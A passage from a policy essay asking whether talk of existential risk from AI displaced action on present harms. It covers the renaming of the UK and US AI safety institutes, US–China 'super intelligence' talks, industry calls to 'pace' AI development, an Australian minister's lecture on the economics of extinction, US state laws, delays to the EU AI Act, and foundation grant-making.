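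Persuading governments to act on the existential framing would carry its own danger. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that whoever defines what humanity needs may pass off the interests of a few powerful states as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government that claims emergency powers to deal with a possible harm could keep them indefinitely, because the possibility never quite goes away.

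### From safety to security

The first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the most plausible case of a government adopting the vocabulary of existential risk. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, the organisers concentrated on misuse, such as biological attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left other harms to forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said they did not mean to minimise those harms.

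The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 can't have started the British government's concern about existential risk from AI. Hobson and Corry cite a newspaper report from 25 May that the prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI after Rishi Sunak met the heads of AI companies. But the signatories and other researchers had been giving similar warnings for months, and it is hard to see why loss of control would have been one of only two subjects at Britain's AI summit without those warnings. The vocabulary probably helped to cause that choice of subject, though ChatGPT's success and Sunak's wish for Britain to lead on AI must have helped too.

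The institute that Britain launched at the summit had a broader task. The government told Parliament that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for testing: misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of control. Ministers avoided the term "existential risk" when explaining loss of control, but they wrote that some experts feared "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences", which is close to the definition of the term.

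Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

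| Danger | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Central | Central |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Cybercrime in general | New team on criminal misuse | Not among the examples |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not among the examples |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, in a later letter | Not among the examples |
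| Influence through foreign AI | Not singled out | Tests of models "wherever they come from" | Included |

The British changes don't fit the distraction hypothesis well. The institute's work included bias in late 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, and the institute dropped it when ministers started to talk about security. The government still addressed present harms that involve a criminal, such as fraud, but gave up those that may have no culprit, such as a program that rejects black applicants although nobody designed it to. Talk of enemies and offenders seems to have led the government to separate present harms in this way, which talk of extinction had not done.

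It is less clear whether the institute's daily work changed much. Kyle said in the announcement that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. If so, the new name and remit described work it was already doing. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was alarmed by the change, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

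Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. Some of the work had therefore moved rather than ended. In the same letter he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The earlier announcement had dropped any mention of loss of control, but the institute continued to fund work on it. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

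Kyle gave several reasons for the new name, including economic growth, public expectations and the growing ability of AI to help attackers. Fortune (2025) reports the renaming alongside a wider turn that week against being risk-averse about AI. Any of these could explain the change of remit even if the word "security" had no influence, so the evidence shows only that the new name accompanied the decision.

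A less obvious change was in whom the institute was supposed to protect. In 2023, ministers wanted to protect "the UK and humanity" from being surprised by AI. In February 2025, the government called on the democratic world to maintain its leadership in the technology (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In Sears's terms, this was a move from securing humanity towards securing a nation and its allies. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, went further in a speech summarised in the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. In the institute's original remit, "control" had meant people's control over machines. Kendall wanted Britain to have more control over a technology that other countries supply, and proposed to support British companies and computer chips.

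A change of government is a simpler explanation for the American case. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute's job as defining the risks of AI and advising people on how to reduce them. Voters then replaced Biden with Donald Trump, who wanted less regulation, and his commerce secretary changed the institute's name and job together. The renamed institute, CAISI, still tests AI systems, but it also has to resist what the administration sees as burdensome foreign rules. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, described it in June as industry's main point of contact in the government.

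Lutnick was selective in replacing safety with national security. He gave CAISI security work of his own choosing, but according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he also complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The new remit offers support for both views, because it kept testing for biological weapons but changed the broader purpose. For existential risk, the word "demonstrable" in the remit may matter more than the missing word "safety". Nobody can demonstrate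 a permanent loss of control before it happens, so an official could cite the remit as a reason to ignore that risk. But an official could also count an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a demonstration.

### "Super intelligence" and "pacing"

By September 2026, Trump's administration was using "super intelligence", a more dramatic term than any in Biden's order. After Trump met Xi Jinping, American officials announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They said both sides had agreed to the term, but Chinese officials called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in their own statement. A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

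People who warn of extinction have used "superintelligence" for years, but the term describes an ability rather than a danger. A president can also use it to boast about what his country will build, so its adoption in Washington is weak evidence that the government has accepted the warnings. Trump continued to promise that he would not stifle AI, and the accord placed no new legal restrictions on companies.

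The dialogue could matter more. Sears thought that great powers protect humanity only when they see the same danger, and regular talks are one way to find out whether they do. The two governments couldn't agree on a name, which suggests they had made little progress, although diplomats often accept such differences. The break-in and the warnings from inside the companies came before both agreements, so they explain the timing better than the new term does, which officials introduced in the agreements themselves.

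Companies had meanwhile adopted the word "pace". A letter from AI company employees in July 2026 framed the problem as one of pace, and Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The word suggests restraint without giving up the race. When people hear "pause" or "stop", they ask when and for how long. Someone who wants a ten-year halt and someone who wants a slightly later product launch can both sign a statement about "pace", much as people with different aims could sign one about "mitigating" risk in 2023.

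Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would take the same step. His pledge responded directly to Amodei's essay, so this is stronger evidence than most that a text led to a decision. But he was matching a specific offer, and might have done so whatever the essay's title. Neither company promised a particular pace, and evaluators inside a company don't slow it down unless someone acts on what they find.

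### An Australian minister on the cost of extinction

A government minister has also used the language of cost and benefit. Andrew Leigh, an economist and junior minister in Australia's Treasury, gave a lecture in May 2026 on how economists should think about human extinction. The Treasury published the text as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

Leigh starts from a standard formula for a society's welfare over time:

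*W* = E ∫ e^(−*ρt*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*.

Here *c*ₜ is what people consume at time *t*, *u* is how much good it does them, and *ρ* is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. *S*ₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers *c* until the economy recovers, while extinction sets *S* to 0 and removes every later term from the sum. Leigh concludes that extinction differs in kind from a recession or a war, because no later generation can repair it.

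A discount rate can make huge losses of life in the far future look small. At 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years' time, a weighting that Leigh thinks few people would accept.

He then explains why governments spend so little. People who aren't born yet can't vote. Each country hopes others will pay for safety that benefits everyone, and a company profits from a more capable model but not from a safer world. Politicians also get no credit for preventing a disaster. He wants officials to consider how a new technology affects not only jobs and growth but also the "hazard rate", the chance of extinction in a given period.

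Leigh's lecture misdescribes two figures from the research it cites. He gives Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, although Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe. He also presents just over 8 per cent of GDP as the baseline in Jones's model, but that is the average of the model's simulations, and the baseline was nearly twice as high. Neither mistake changes his argument much, but a civil servant who took either number from the lecture would misunderstand what it measures.

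Leigh announced no laws or spending in the lecture, and said he did not aim to advocate a single policy. He had published a book about existential risk in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the lecture shows a minister bringing a long-held interest into office. If Treasury officials began to include an estimate of the hazard rate in their advice on AI, that would be evidence of a wider change in government.

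### Did laws on present harms stall?

Bills on AI's present harms increased in the United States in 2023, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction displaced such laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI that year, more than five times as many as in 2022, and passed 14. Many of the new laws dealt with issues such as privacy, elections and the government's own use of AI. Three states, for example, passed laws on AI-generated content and deepfakes in political advertising.

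Hatz and colleagues also surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance and misinformation. Across the two surveys, 80 per cent favoured stricter privacy rules, 76 per cent favoured retraining for workers, and 52 per cent wanted audits of hiring systems for bias.

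These figures make a general collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. They don't show that warnings of extinction helped, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and could have caused the whole increase. Legislators might also have introduced more bills on bias if nobody had mentioned extinction, though they had introduced only about 35 AI bills the year before and had plenty of room for more.

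Later state laws cover both catastrophic risks and more immediate harms. In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and another that makes companies protect children and suicidal users of companion chatbots. In the first law, legislators translated the fear for humanity's survival into a threshold that courts could apply, defining a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Newsom vetoed a Californian bill to limit automated decisions about discipline and dismissal, objecting that it was too broad and would burden businesses. He did not claim that larger dangers deserved the attention instead.

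Europe looks more like a case of displacement. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until at least December 2027. The European Commission still gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned. Officials can therefore already enforce rules that include duties on the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, while job applicants have to wait for protection.

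The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but left its powers over large models alone. Concern about competitiveness seems to explain this better than the extinction frame does, although a critic of that frame would have predicted the same result. Businesses had lobbied against the cost of the high-risk rules, and European leaders feared falling further behind the United States and China. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The high-risk rules apply to a great many firms, while the rules for large models apply to a handful, most of them foreign, so the high-risk rules were bound to meet more resistance at home. The EU also used the same package to ban AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Officials would be unlikely to have added a ban on such a present harm if they had postponed the high-risk rules to make time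 for extinction risk. Talk of catastrophe at most made it easier to leave the powers over large models alone.

### Did the money move?

One would most expect wording to change the decisions of funders, because some of them openly choose grants by calculation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had directed $336 million to AI safety research, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, so these criteria partly explain its grants.

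In 2021 the same foundation moved money away from a present injustice when it turned its programme on American criminal justice into a separate organisation, with $50 million to start. It did so partly because it expected other grants to do more good per dollar. It was mainly comparing prison reform with health programmes in poor countries, where the money can save lives now, so the risk of extinction had little to do with the decision. The foundation also divides its money between different moral outlooks, which keeps a very large estimate of future lives from determining the whole budget.

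Other foundations have committed large sums to present concerns. In October 2025, ten of them, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as work, education and democracy. Talk of extinction had been prominent for more than two years by then, and it had not stopped these foundations from funding other concerns. It may even have encouraged them, if they wanted to offer an alternative.

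Neither total shows how much campaigns against biased software would have received otherwise. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to AI safety and nothing to a group that helps people whom facial recognition has misidentified. If the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on malaria, the group has lost nothing. If the foundation had funded the group for years and then wrote that preventing extinction was a better use of the grant, the group has been displaced in the way critics fear. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to follow the same funders from before 2023 through 2026, sort their grants by purpose, and read their rejection letters. Comparing totals across the field can't replace this, because research on catastrophe and civil rights work often have different funders.
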